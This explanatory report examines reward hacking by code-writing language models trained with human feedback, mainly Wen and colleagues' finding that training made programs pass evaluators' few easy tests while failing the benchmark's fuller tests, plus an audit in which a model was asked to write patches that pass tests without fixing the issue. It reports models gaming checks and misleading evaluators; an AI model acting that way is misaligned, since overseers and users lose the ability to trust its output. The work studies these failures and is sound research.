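# Reward hacking of human-written unit tests by code-generating language models trained with human feedback

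## Unit tests, human feedback and reward hacking

Developers train language models in part on people's judgements of the models' output. People judging a program often run a few small tests, and training for their approval can produce programs that pass those tests but are still wrong. In an example from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an evaluator with Python experience wrote four tests for a model's program, saw it pass all four, and recorded 100% confidence that it was correct. The program passed only 26.8% of the larger set of tests that came with the problem.

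Before the training, the same model's program for that problem failed the first test an evaluator wrote for it and passed none of the larger set. The training therefore improved the program a little, but improved its appearance much more.

### What passing a test establishes

A unit test, as the term appears in this research, is a fixed input to a program together with the output the program should give. Take the task of printing the largest number in a list. One unit test for it is:

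```
input:            3 8 5
expected output:  8
```

Each unit test gives the program an input and compares what it prints with the expected output. Software engineers often use the term "unit test" more narrowly. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, defines unit testing as checking separately testable parts of a program in isolation. The programs here are short solutions to self-contained problems, and each test runs the whole program.

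Suppose a program does the task like this:

```
largest = 0
for x in numbers:
    if x > largest:
        largest = x
print(largest)
```

A program meant to print the largest number in a list might go through the list and keep the largest number found so far, starting from 0. Given 3 8 5, it prints 8, and it is right whenever the list contains a positive number. Given −4 −2 −9, it prints 0, which is not in the list. Such a program is partially correct, meaning that it gives the right output on some valid inputs and the wrong output on others. A tester who tries only lists with a positive number will never see it fail.

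Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a piece of hardware that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds per multiplication would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases.

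Dijkstra's solution was to reason about the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. A human evaluator can do the same by reading the code, and an experienced reader may spot the faulty 0 at once in five lines like those above. This is much harder in a long program with tangled logic, and an evaluator who gives up on reading the code can only test a sample of inputs.

A sample of inputs can still provide good evidence about a program. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how the tester picks the inputs, since methods of selecting tests differ vastly in effectiveness, according to SWEBOK. For example, testing the program above on one list of negative numbers reveals more than testing it on fifty lists of positive ones. It also depends on how the program was produced. Passing the tests is a fair sign of quality if the program's author paid no attention to them,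 but a weaker sign if a long process of trial and error kept whatever passed similar tests. Training a model with human feedback can be such a process.

### How training on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of a model's output to train it on goals that are hard to specify. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model as the standard one.

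The recipe starts from a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it to predict examples of good answers token by token, using about 10,000 examples in the standard recipe. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, turns a model that only continues text into one that answers prompts. For programming, the examples can be problems paired with correct solutions.

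Next, people judge the model's answers. Usually they see two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. People are too slow and too expensive to score every answer that the later training needs, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a single number. In the most common version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

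P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Other automatic substitutes for human judgment can replace the reward model. For programs, Wen and colleagues used a rule that ran two easy tests and required no preference labels.

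The last step optimises the language model against this stand-in, classically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the model writes answers to a batch of requests and the stand-in scores them. PPO compares each score with an estimate of the model's expected score, then makes the tokens in better-than-expected answers more likely and those in worse-than-expected answers less likely. Large steps can damage the model, so PPO limits them. Once a token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, say 20%, that token stops contributing to updates until the model has written a new batch. Most implementations also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting point.

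In this loop, only the reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so training does not penalize errors that the reward does not capture.

Developers no longer rely only on RLHF after pretraining. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as having gone through many successive rounds of training, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of the answer replaces the model of human preferences. For programs, the natural check is to run tests. This removes the human judge, but as Dijkstra pointed out, tests can show that a program has bugs, not that it has none.

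### Three rewards for one program

Three different things can go by the name of "the reward" in RLHF, and Wen and colleagues keep them apart.

The *oracle reward* is the score that developers actually want the model to maximise. For programs, it is 1 if the program passes all the original tests, which come with each problem in the APPS programming benchmark, and 0 otherwise. The *human reward* is the judgement of a person with limited time. In the programming study, it is 1 if an evaluator, given ten minutes, is more than 50% confident that the program is correct. The *training reward* is an automatic substitute for the human reward, and the optimisation uses only this reward.

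The faulty program for finding the largest number shows how they can differ. Suppose the benchmark tests it on a list of negative numbers, but neither the automatic rule nor the evaluator does.

| Reward | What decides it | Result for the faulty program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | An automatic rule runs two easy tests | Passes both | 1 |
| Human reward | An evaluator runs four tests of their own | Passes all four, and the evaluator approves | 1 |
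| Oracle reward | All the original tests | Fails on −4 −2 −9 | 0 |

A program could also satisfy the automatic rule and fail to convince the evaluator, for instance because the evaluator happened to try a negative number. That is a nuisance for the developer, but someone has noticed. In the case shown in the table nobody has. (The original tests are a finite sample too, so an oracle reward of 1 is strong evidence of correctness and no proof of it.)

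The human reward and the oracle reward differ because human evaluators take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A training reward derived from their judgements has the same weaknesses. Wen and colleagues therefore hypothesize that a model that learns to exploit the flaws in the training reward may also exploit the same flaws in people.

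### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. A common example is a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. A policy is a way of behaving, here a model in a particular state of training. Suppose one model solves half of its problems and writes programs that crash on the rest. It averages 0.5 on both the training reward and the oracle reward. Another model solves 40% of the problems and, for a further 50%, writes partially correct programs that pass the easy tests. It averages 0.9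 on the training reward and 0.4 on the oracle reward. The second model scores higher on the training reward but lower on the oracle reward, so the two reward functions are hackable.

This definition is very easy to satisfy. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions fail to meet it only if one of them is constant and so ranks no policy above another. Almost any useful proxy is then hackable, so "hackable" describes a risk that a reward carries, whether or not any training run has gone wrong.

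*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition of reward hacking meant to pick out actual failures. It requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy pushes the true reward below the base policy's level. The correlation requirement excludes proxies that were never sensible, and the base policy supplies a threshold for calling the outcome bad. Under this definition, a training run that raised approval but left correctness unchanged would not count as hacking, although it would fit the looser description at the start of this discussion. Some definitions are narrower still, such as those that cover only tampering with the machinery that computes the reward.

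The broader pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version, which Lambert also quotes, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, credit this wording to Hoskin in 1996. They studied the effects of increasing optimisation against an imperfect reward model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that performance as measured by a stronger reward model can eventually fall. The same happened when they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, so the problem is not limited to reinforcement learning.

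An example with invented numbers shows how the law applies to tests. A model writes 100 programs, 40 right and 60 wrong. An evaluator's few tests expose 48 of the wrong ones. The evaluator accepts the other 52 programs, of which 40, or 77%, are right. The false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that the evaluator accepts, is 12 out of 60, or 20%.

If training then removes only the crashes and blunders that simple tests catch, 60 programs are still wrong, but the same tests expose only 24 of them. The evaluator accepts 76 programs, of which 53% are correct. Approval has risen by 24 percentage points and the false positive rate has tripled, while correctness has not changed. Passing the tests used to be decent evidence of correctness because most faulty programs failed on simple inputs, but training has removed many of those failures without making the programs correct.

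Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting because over-optimisation does not require the model to memorise anything. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new problems, but the proxy does not accurately measure the intended goal. Checking the model on fresh problems will therefore not reveal the fault if the check uses the same kind of easy test.

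Most earlier work on reward hacking dealt only with the training reward. Wen and colleagues argue that hacking this reward is easier and less harmful than hacking the human reward. It is less harmful because people can reject output they recognise as bad. They give two reasons why it is easier. First, the training rewards in earlier work were usually simple. For example, a model trained to score highly on ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality, produced barely readable summaries. Second, a model receives the training reward directly but never receives the human reward. To hack the human reward, it must learn behaviour that also misleads people whose judgements were not used in its training. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry when nobody planned it.

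How much the missing human verdicts matter depends on how closely the training reward resembles the eventual judge. Exploiting a word-matching formula probably wouldn't fool a human reader. But a model that learns to pass simple tests while failing harder cases could well fool a person who also writes simple tests, even if the model has never seen that person's tests.

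## The benchmark's original tests and what passing them shows

Wen and colleagues took their problems, and the tests for judging whether a program is correct, from the APPS benchmark. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues built the benchmark, described in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), by collecting 10,000 problems and their tests from websites where programmers practise and compete, such as Codeforces, AtCoder and Kattis. The easiest problems involve something like counting the vowels in a string, and the hardest are as difficult as those in the most advanced high school and university programming contests.

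APPS has 131,777 tests, about 13 per problem. The half of the problems set aside for evaluating models averages 21.2 tests per problem, though some have just two. The training half averages only about 5. Wen and colleagues report an average of 34 tests per problem for their data, more than in either half of APPS. They trained on only part of the benchmark (2,148 problems for supervised fine-tuning and 2,165 for reinforcement learning), so their choice of problems may explain the higher figure.

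### Strict accuracy and test case average

Hendrycks and colleagues score models in two ways. Suppose a model writes one program for each of P problems. Problem p has Cₚ tests, and the model's program passes kₚ of them.

test case average = (1/P) × Σₚ (kₚ / Cₚ)

strict accuracy = (1/P) × Σₚ [kₚ = Cₚ]

The square bracket equals 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. A model that passes 10 of 10 tests on one problem and 3 of 4 on another has a test case average of 87.5% and a strict accuracy of 50%.

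GPT-Neo 2.7B, the best model in the 2021 paper, had a test case average of 14.68% and a strict accuracy of 3.90% on the 1,000 introductory problems, so it passed every test on 39 of them. Those 39 account for 3.9 points of its test case average, and the other 10.8 points come from programs that passed some tests and failed others.

The oracle reward in Wen and colleagues' study is strict accuracy applied to a single program. On one problem, the initial model's program passed 58.1% of the original tests and the trained model's program passed 32.6%. Both score 0, as would a program that crashes immediately. This is harsh on a program with one small fault, but partial credit would be a poor way to judge whether a program is correct. The earlier program that starts its search for the largest number at 0 would earn nearly full marks if most of the lists in the tests contained a positive number.

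Strict accuracy also depends on the number of tests, since an extra test can lower it but never raise it. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, every model scored lower as the number of tests grew, including strong reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why the original tests are stricter than an evaluator's

People who set contest problems test programs more thoroughly than an evaluator who has ten minutes to type in a few small examples. They have no such time limit, and they write tests for competitors who will submit anything that might pass. Their tests cover corner cases, such as an empty list or a list of negative numbers, and include inputs far too large to type by hand.

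Large inputs matter because contest problems have time limits, and a slow program can pass every small test. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must add up the distances from every point in a tree, a network that branches out from a root, to that root. A naive program walks from each point back to the root, one link at a time. In a random tree with 100,000 points, the typical walk is short, and the program needs something like a million steps. If the points form a single chain, it needs about 5 billion. Only a very large tree shaped like a chain, or nearly so, will expose the program, so a random large test probably won't.

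APPS is most likely to lack long tests, because Hendrycks and colleagues collected only what the websites showed publicly, and Codeforces does not show tests longer than about 400 characters in full. A study by He and colleagues found that the human-written tests for most contest problems are proprietary and cannot be collected. The original tests in APPS are therefore stricter than an evaluator's tests but probably weaker than the ones the websites run.

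### Wrong programs that pass

Hendrycks and colleagues were concerned about problems with only two or three tests, especially those where the answer is always YES or NO. A program that guesses at random passes two such tests a quarter of the time. They read the GPT-Neo programs that had passed problems with few tests and found that 8 of the 12 that passed two tests were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed three.

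They nevertheless reported a false positive rate below 1%. GPT-Neo correctly solved 4 of the 890 problems that had two tests. The tests accepted 8 of its 886 wrong programs (0.9%), so 8 of the 12 accepted programs (67%) were wrong. When a model rarely writes a correct program, most of the programs that pass can be wrong even if the tests reject 99% of the wrong ones.

Researchers use "false positive rate" for both quantities. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, use it for the share of passing programs that are wrong. Their paper introduced AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for contest problems, and CodeContests, a dataset drawn mainly from Codeforces. For each dataset they compared, they picked 50 problems where one of their models had passed the tests, and checked one passing program per problem by hand. HumanEval, in the table below, has 164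 short Python problems with handwritten tests.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, collected tests only | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with generated tests and filtering | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

To cut the false positive rate from 62% to 4%, Li and colleagues altered existing inputs at random, for example by raising a number or swapping two characters. They kept an altered input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped evaluation problems that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output.

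The last column adds what Li and colleagues call slow positives, programs that give correct answers but would exceed the contest's time or memory limits. Slow positives still made up 42% of passing programs in the improved CodeContests. Swapping characters or raising a number barely changes an input's length, so the generated tests may have caught few slow programs.

The 60% for APPS is a poor guide to how often a single passing program is wrong, because the model had 10,000 attempts at each problem. Suppose the model cannot solve a problem, but each wrong program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the tests by luck. One attempt will almost certainly fail, but among 10,000 attempts about ten will pass, and the problem will look solved. Li and colleagues note that drawing more samples tends to raise the rate. He and colleagues don't mention the number of attempts when they write that 60% of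 the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. Evaluators in the human study judged only one program from each model per problem, so luck matters much less there. The model that Li and colleagues used was also weak by current standards, and a better model writes more correct programs, which lowers the share of passing programs that are wrong.

### Right programs that fail

Adding tests can make a benchmark worse. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% satisfied the constraints of their problems. A problem may specify that a network contains no loops, and randomly altering an input can introduce one. A correct program may then crash or print meaningless output, because its author had no reason to prepare for such an input.

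Wang and colleagues therefore measured two rates for each problem's tests:

true positive rate = correct programs accepted / all correct programs

true negative rate = wrong programs rejected / all wrong programs

The true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests reject. It isn't enough on its own to judge the tests, since tests that reject every program, including correct ones, have a perfect true negative rate.

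Researchers ran 1.72 million old contest submissions, already labelled correct or incorrect, on the CodeContests tests for 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but accepted at most 10% of the correct ones. Correct programs failed because some test inputs were invalid, and because many problems have several valid answers but the dataset accepted only the one it stored. Li and colleagues could not have noticed either fault in their manual check, because they looked only at programs that had passed.

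To create replacement tests, Wang and colleagues had one language model write an input generator and another write a program that checks the inputs against the problem's rules. They counted the problems on which both rates were high. With 25 tests per problem, the new dataset had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests had with 101. With 98, it had almost twice as many as CodeContests. *AetherCode* (2025), another competition benchmark, likewise recommends judging tests by these two rates rather than by their number.

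The labels on those submissions came from the contest websites, whose own tests also let some wrong programs through. *Who Judges the Judge* (2023) examined 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems and found at least one wrong program for 43.4% of the problems. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, studied AtCoder, one of the websites behind APPS. They gave a coding agent a problem description and one correct solution, and asked it for tests that would catch faulty programs. The agent saw neither AtCoder's tests nor the programs under examination. Of 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted, 589, or 2.9%, crashed or gave a wrong answer on a valid input. Four more agents brought the total to at least 906, or 4.4%.

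AtCoder's tests were still slightly better than any agent's at catching programs that AtCoder had rejected. So even very good tests accept some wrong programs, though far fewer than one would expect from the 2022 figure of 60%. Part of the difference is that Xie and colleagues studied contest entries by people, who do not submit thousands of attempts and keep the luckiest. They also studied AtCoder's own tests, not the tests a benchmark's builders could collect.

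### Tests that serve as rewards

Developers also train models to repair real software, using a project's tests as the reward. The model receives an issue (a report of a fault) and writes a patch (a change to the existing code). *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such tests accept a wrong patch.

Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from Python projects, and asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan showed the model the issue, the tests, and the start of the reference fix, and told it not to copy the fix. Another model then wrote a short script for each task that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with those of the reference fix. On 22.4% of the tasks, the first model wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved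 differently from the reference fix. When a stronger model wrote the patches, the rate rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. It was 32.0% when Rajan withheld the reference fix from the stronger model.

Comparing behaviour with the reference fix was essential. Rajan's original version reported 28.6%, but on three of the 14 tasks behind that figure, the only passing patches were the reference fix itself. Behaving differently from the reference fix does not prove that a patch is wrong, since an issue may leave some behaviour unspecified. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers the rates from 22.4% to 8.2% and from 57.8% to 21.8%. The sample is also small and covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

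These percentages describe what the tests would allow if a model searched for gaps in them. To find out what tests had actually rewarded, Rajan examined trajectories (records of a model's work) from a public training set, whose builders had kept each one because its patch passed the tests. Rajan left out patches identical to the reference fix and ran 873 of the others alongside it. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix on an input that the issue described. A language model reviewed those cases, dismissed many as harmless, and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. Two other model reviews put the plausible range at 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of the cases, so the estimate depends on the judgement of models from one family.

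The same procedure gave 5.4% on a second training set and 2.3% on a third. In November, Rajan also checked 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. That is a minimum, because Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if several model reviews agreed. The rates come from different tasks and checks, so they do not establish a trend, but all are far below the rate a deliberate search can achieve.

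Rajan also asked a model to write extra tests that would reject the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that ran properly, 61.9% failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected a correct solution. A second model judged whether each new test blocked a given wrong patch. Rajan could check 61 of its "yes" answers by running the test, and 31 were right. Running every new test on the reference fix removes those that reject correct work, but some of the remaining tests also accept the wrong patch and so add nothing.

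### What "incorrect" means in the human study

In the human study, a program counts as incorrect if it fails at least one original test. If the test is valid, that failure proves the program incorrect. A program that passes every test may still contain an error, so the study may undercount incorrect programs and overstate each model's correctness. It also scored evaluators as right if they approved such a program and wrong if they spotted the error.

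This matters less for the study's false positive rate, which excludes wrong programs that passed every test. To compare the two models fairly, Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on problems where both models' programs had failed an original test.

The tests can also err by rejecting correct programs, which would affect the false positive rate. According to Wang and colleagues, APPS has no special checks for problems with several valid answers, and He and colleagues needed such checks for 25.4% of the problems in their own dataset. A correct program that prints a different valid answer can therefore fail, and an evaluator who rightly approved it would count as misled. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that APPS never rejects correct programs, because its tests come from websites with many users. That is a good reason to trust the expected outputs, but not to treat them as the only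 valid ones. Such errors could inflate the false positive rate for both models, but they could make it rise after training only if evaluators approved more of these wrongly rejected programs from the trained model than from the initial one.

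## The tests that human evaluators write

In the programming study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model solved a problem correctly. They worked on a web page that showed the problem and the program and let them run the program on their own inputs. The page blocked copying, so they could not paste the code into ChatGPT.

A unit test takes seconds to run and check, but working out the expected output by hand is slow and quickly gets harder as the input grows. A screenshot of the page shows a problem in which a beginner wants to learn several algorithms from books. Each book has a price and raises the beginner's understanding of each algorithm by a stated amount. The program must find the cheapest set of books that brings every algorithm up to a required level. A person can check all eight possible sets of three books, but ten books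 have 1,024 possible sets.

Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to keep their inputs short. They could write a correct program and compare its output with the model's on long inputs, but then they would have to solve a contest problem within the ten minutes. They could also pick a long input with an obvious answer, such as a huge list of books that includes a free one covering everything, but a faulty program will often produce the right answer for such an input too.

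### The pilot study

Before training the model, Wen and colleagues ran a pilot study of how their evaluators judged programs. The evaluators often relied on simple unit tests, writing an average of 2.4 per program, and they avoided complex values such as large integers or strings. Wen and colleagues based the automatic training reward on this finding.

The evaluators were experienced Python programmers, and Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates for careless mistakes such as typing a test in the wrong format and then marking the program wrong. Evaluators in the main study wrote similarly few tests. In the five programming cases printed in the paper's appendix, they wrote between two and five tests for the trained model's program, though these cases are illustrations, not a random sample.

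### A wrong program that passes every short test

One problem in the study concerns a queue at a cinema. A ticket costs 25 roubles, and each customer has a single note worth 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no change. The program must print YES if the clerk can serve everyone in order and NO otherwise. The queue can contain up to 100,000 people.

A customer who pays with a 50 needs a 25 in change. One who pays with a 100 needs 75, which can be a 50 and a 25, or three 25s. The clerk should give the 50 and the 25 whenever possible, because a 50 is useful only as change for a 100, while 25s are useful for both. Suppose a program does it the other way round. This is its rule for a customer who pays with a 100:

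```
if twentyfives >= 3:
    twentyfives -= 3
elif fifties >= 1 and twentyfives >= 1:
    fifties -= 1
    twentyfives -= 1
else:
    answer = "NO"
```

A correct program tries the same two options in the opposite order. The table shows the notes the clerk still has for change as each program processes the queue 25 25 25 25 50 100 50.

| Customer pays | Correct program | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|
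| 25, four times | four 25s | four 25s |
| 50 | three 25s, one 50 | three 25s, one 50 |
| 100 | two 25s | one 50 |
| 50 | one 25, one 50 | no 25 to give |
| Answer | YES | NO |

The order of the options matters only if the clerk holds at least three 25s and a 50 when someone pays with a 100. That requires four earlier customers with a 25 and one with a 50, so the 100 can come sixth at the earliest. For the programs' answers to differ, another customer must then need a 25 that the wrong program has already given away. The two programs therefore agree on all 1,092 possible queues of one to six customers and disagree on only four of the 2,187 queues of seven.

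An evaluator might test the queues 25 25 50, 25 100 and 25 25 50 100. The wrong program correctly answers YES, NO and YES, and it would pass any number of further tests of that size. A long random queue is also unlikely to expose the error, because if each note is equally likely, two thirds of such queues begin with a 50 or a 100, so both programs answer NO at the first customer.

The seven-number queue that exposes the fault is hard to think of, although a person can work out its answer in a minute. An evaluator who noticed the order of the two options in the code could construct the queue on purpose, but one who treats the program as a black box has little reason to try it.

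This wrong program is invented. The one that the trained model wrote for the problem was wrong in a more tangled way, and it passed all five tests that an evaluator wrote for it. Evaluators caught the initial model's program by reading it. According to Wen and colleagues, it gave itself away with lines that look up the notes of the two previous customers, which would crash when there are no previous customers. (In Python they would not crash. An index of −1 means the last item in a list, so the program would look at the back of the queue, at people who have not paid yet. The evaluators were still right to reject it.)

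### Different people write similar tests

Edwards and Shams (2014), in *Do student programmers all tend to write the same software tests?*, found that students mostly wrote similar tests, so a gap in one evaluator's tests may also appear in another's. They used 101 programs from a university data structures course, in which students built a queue in two different ways and wrote their own tests for it. Part of the grade depended on branch coverage, the share of the code's branches, such as the two outcomes of each "if", that the tests run.

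On average, the students' tests covered 95.4% of the branches in their own programs but detected only 13.6% of the faults that Edwards and Shams estimated were in the whole collection of programs. About 90% of the test suites were highly similar to one another. Most students wrote happy-path tests, which try expected input and leave out rare or extreme cases.

Tests can run every branch of a program and still miss its bug, as the ticket program shows. Four short queues (25 25 25 100, then 25 25 50 100, then 25 100, then a single 50) run every branch of the incorrect program, and it answers all four correctly. Each branch works on its own, and the fault appears only when one choice of change leaves the clerk short for a later customer.

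The 13.6% is a share of faults, but an evaluator needs to find only one fault to reject a program. Buffardi and Valdivia, in *The Significance of Positive Verification in Unit Test Assessment* (2019), measured how many faulty programs students' tests reject. They gave software engineering students a quiz in which each student wrote a program for a board game and tests for it, then ran every student's tests on every student's program. On average, a student's tests rejected 82% of the faulty programs. Tests that miss most faults can still reject most faulty programs, because many of those programs contain an easy fault alongside the hard ones. If training removes the easy faults and leaves the hard ones, such tests will no longer reject most faulty programs.

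The same tests also rejected 38% of the correct programs on average. Some students had evidently expected the wrong behaviour. An evaluator who works out an answer by hand can make the same mistake and reject a correct program, although someone checking a single program can redo the calculation.

Course grades may have encouraged the students in the 2014 study to aim for coverage. Bijlsma, Doorn and colleagues removed that incentive in *How do students test software units?* (2021). They gave four small exercises to 31 first-year students who had never been taught testing, and asked which tests would show whether a function was correct. For three of the exercises the students could read the code, but they worked on paper and could not run it.

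One exercise used code meant to find the longest run of days below zero in a list of temperatures. The code started its count at −1 instead of 0, so its answer was right for a run in the middle of the list but one day too short for a run at the start. Eleven students proposed a single test, such as a list with at least one temperature below zero. Of the 22 who said whether the code was correct, half thought it was, and seven produced a test that exposed the error. They spent an average of 6 minutes and 42 seconds on the exercise. In the survey afterwards, 79% agreed that they tested programs by systematically checking all possible inputs.

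Bijlsma and colleagues describe this code as having one error, which they planted in how it handles the start of the list, but they overlooked a second in the printed version. The code records a cold spell only when a warmer day follows, so it ignores any spell that lasts until the end of the list. For the temperatures 3, −1, −2, it returns 0 instead of 2.

Reading the code did help on another exercise, where the function had to find the position of the smallest number but skipped the first item. Of 25 students, 21 noticed something was wrong, and 19 wrote a valid test for it. Yet 13 of 23 also said the one correct function was wrong. These students were beginners with little at stake, and several admitted to making little effort, so their error rates are weak evidence about experienced programmers. But nearly all the students interviewed for *How relative novices make sense of code coverage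 and mutation-based feedback* also began with a happy-path test when they were given no feedback on their tests.

### Whether experience changes the habit

Bijlsma and colleagues write that professionals also rely on happy-path tests, citing *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994). In those experiments, testers at every level of expertise favoured tests that would confirm that a program worked over tests that might prove it wrong. Greater expertise and more complete specifications seemed to reduce the bias but did not remove it. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, a review by Leventhal, Teasley and others, reports about four confirming tests for each one that challenges the program.

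The most expert testers in the 1994 experiments were senior and graduate students in computer science, so the experiments are weak evidence about professionals. Causevic and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in industry and also found significantly more positive tests than negative ones, although the negative tests were more likely to find defects.

Leventhal and colleagues counted a test as positive if its input was valid and as negative if it was invalid, such as a letter where the program expects a number. This meaning of "positive" differs slightly from "happy-path", since the seven-customer queue is valid input and would count as positive even though it exposes the fault. Contest problems also guarantee valid input, so evaluators have no reason to write negative tests. The experiments therefore support a general tendency to check that a program works, but the ratio of four to one does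 not apply to the evaluators in the programming study.

Time pressure may strengthen the tendency. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) compared tests of behaviour that a specification describes with tests of situations it leaves open. Testers wrote more of the first kind, and the combined results of four experiments showed that time pressure increased this bias. The first experiment, with master's students in Finland, found no such increase when one group had 30 minutes and the other 60. Ten minutes to read a problem, read a program and test it is less than either group had, though the task is also smaller.

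### How people check AI-written code at work

Surveys from late 2026 suggest that people who use AI to write code often check it by running it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 73.3% of 116 respondents said they ran the code and checked its output, 66.4% said they traced its logic mentally, and only 26.7% said they used unit tests. A quarter thoroughly read every line before running the code. All but one respondent had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and those who read more carefully reported this less often.

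*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports how developers check the work of coding agents, which can change many files on their own. Of these developers, 63% compared the result with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines, and 38% relied on automated tests or similar checks. About half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and more than two thirds agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

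Scientists seem to test code the least formally. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of scientists' descriptions of how they checked generated code mentioned running it to check for errors, 22.5% mentioned inspecting the output, and 2.8% mentioned a test suite. The last figure is probably an underestimate, because a description counted only if it clearly referred to a suite.

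Most respondents in these surveys probably took "unit test" to mean test code that they keep and rerun, so the figures may leave out people who ran a program once on an input whose answer they knew. Checking only that a program runs without errors is weaker than such a run, because there is no expected output to compare. The study's evaluators had two or three worked-out answers per program, so they may have checked more carefully than many people do at work. But professionals often have colleagues who review the code, existing tests for the rest of the project, and more than ten minutes. They can also find faults later, when people use the program.

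The evaluators had none of these aids, and the original tests were the only check on their verdicts. The two sets of tests compare as follows.

| | Evaluator-written tests | Original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A person checking one program | People who set programming problems |
| Time | Part of a ten-minute evaluation | No fixed limit |
| Number | 2.4 per program on average in the pilot | 34 per problem on average |
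| Typical input | Short and ordinary, with an answer that a person can work out | Ordinary cases, corner cases and some larger inputs |
| Visibility to the model | None, during training or afterwards | Not part of the model's input, but the two easiest per problem determine the training reward |
| Use | Help the evaluator reach a verdict, the human reward | Decide whether the program counts as correct, the oracle reward |

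## A training reward that imitates evaluators

Wen and colleagues trained the programming model without human preference labels. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they replaced the evaluator with a rule that runs two easy tests. The rule imitates the simple tests that evaluators wrote in the pilot study.

Many summaries of the study miss this, which is easy to do because Wen and colleagues describe "a standard RLHF pipeline" in the abstract and do not mention the rule there. That description better fits the other half of the study, in which models answered questions about long passages. For that half, the researchers trained one reward model on 8,525 individual judgements of answers and another on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Collecting 8,525 judgements of programs at ten minutes each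 would take about 1,420 hours, while the human study for both halves took 150 hours.

The programming half works more like reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, except that its automatic check is deliberately weak. It provides direct evidence about training against a few easy tests, but doesn't establish whether real preference labels would have the same effect.

### The two simplest tests

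The rule scores each program as follows:

training reward = 1 if the program passes the two simplest original tests of its problem, and 0 otherwise

The initial model writes several programs for the problem, and each program is run on every original test. A test's simplicity is the number of these programs that pass it, and the two simplest tests are kept.

Suppose the task is again to print the largest number in a list, the problem has five original tests, and the initial model has written ten programs. The column headings show the tests' inputs.

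| Sampled programs | 7 | 3 8 5 | 10 2 9 | −6 | −4 −2 −9 | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct programs | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| Three that start from 0 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 1 |
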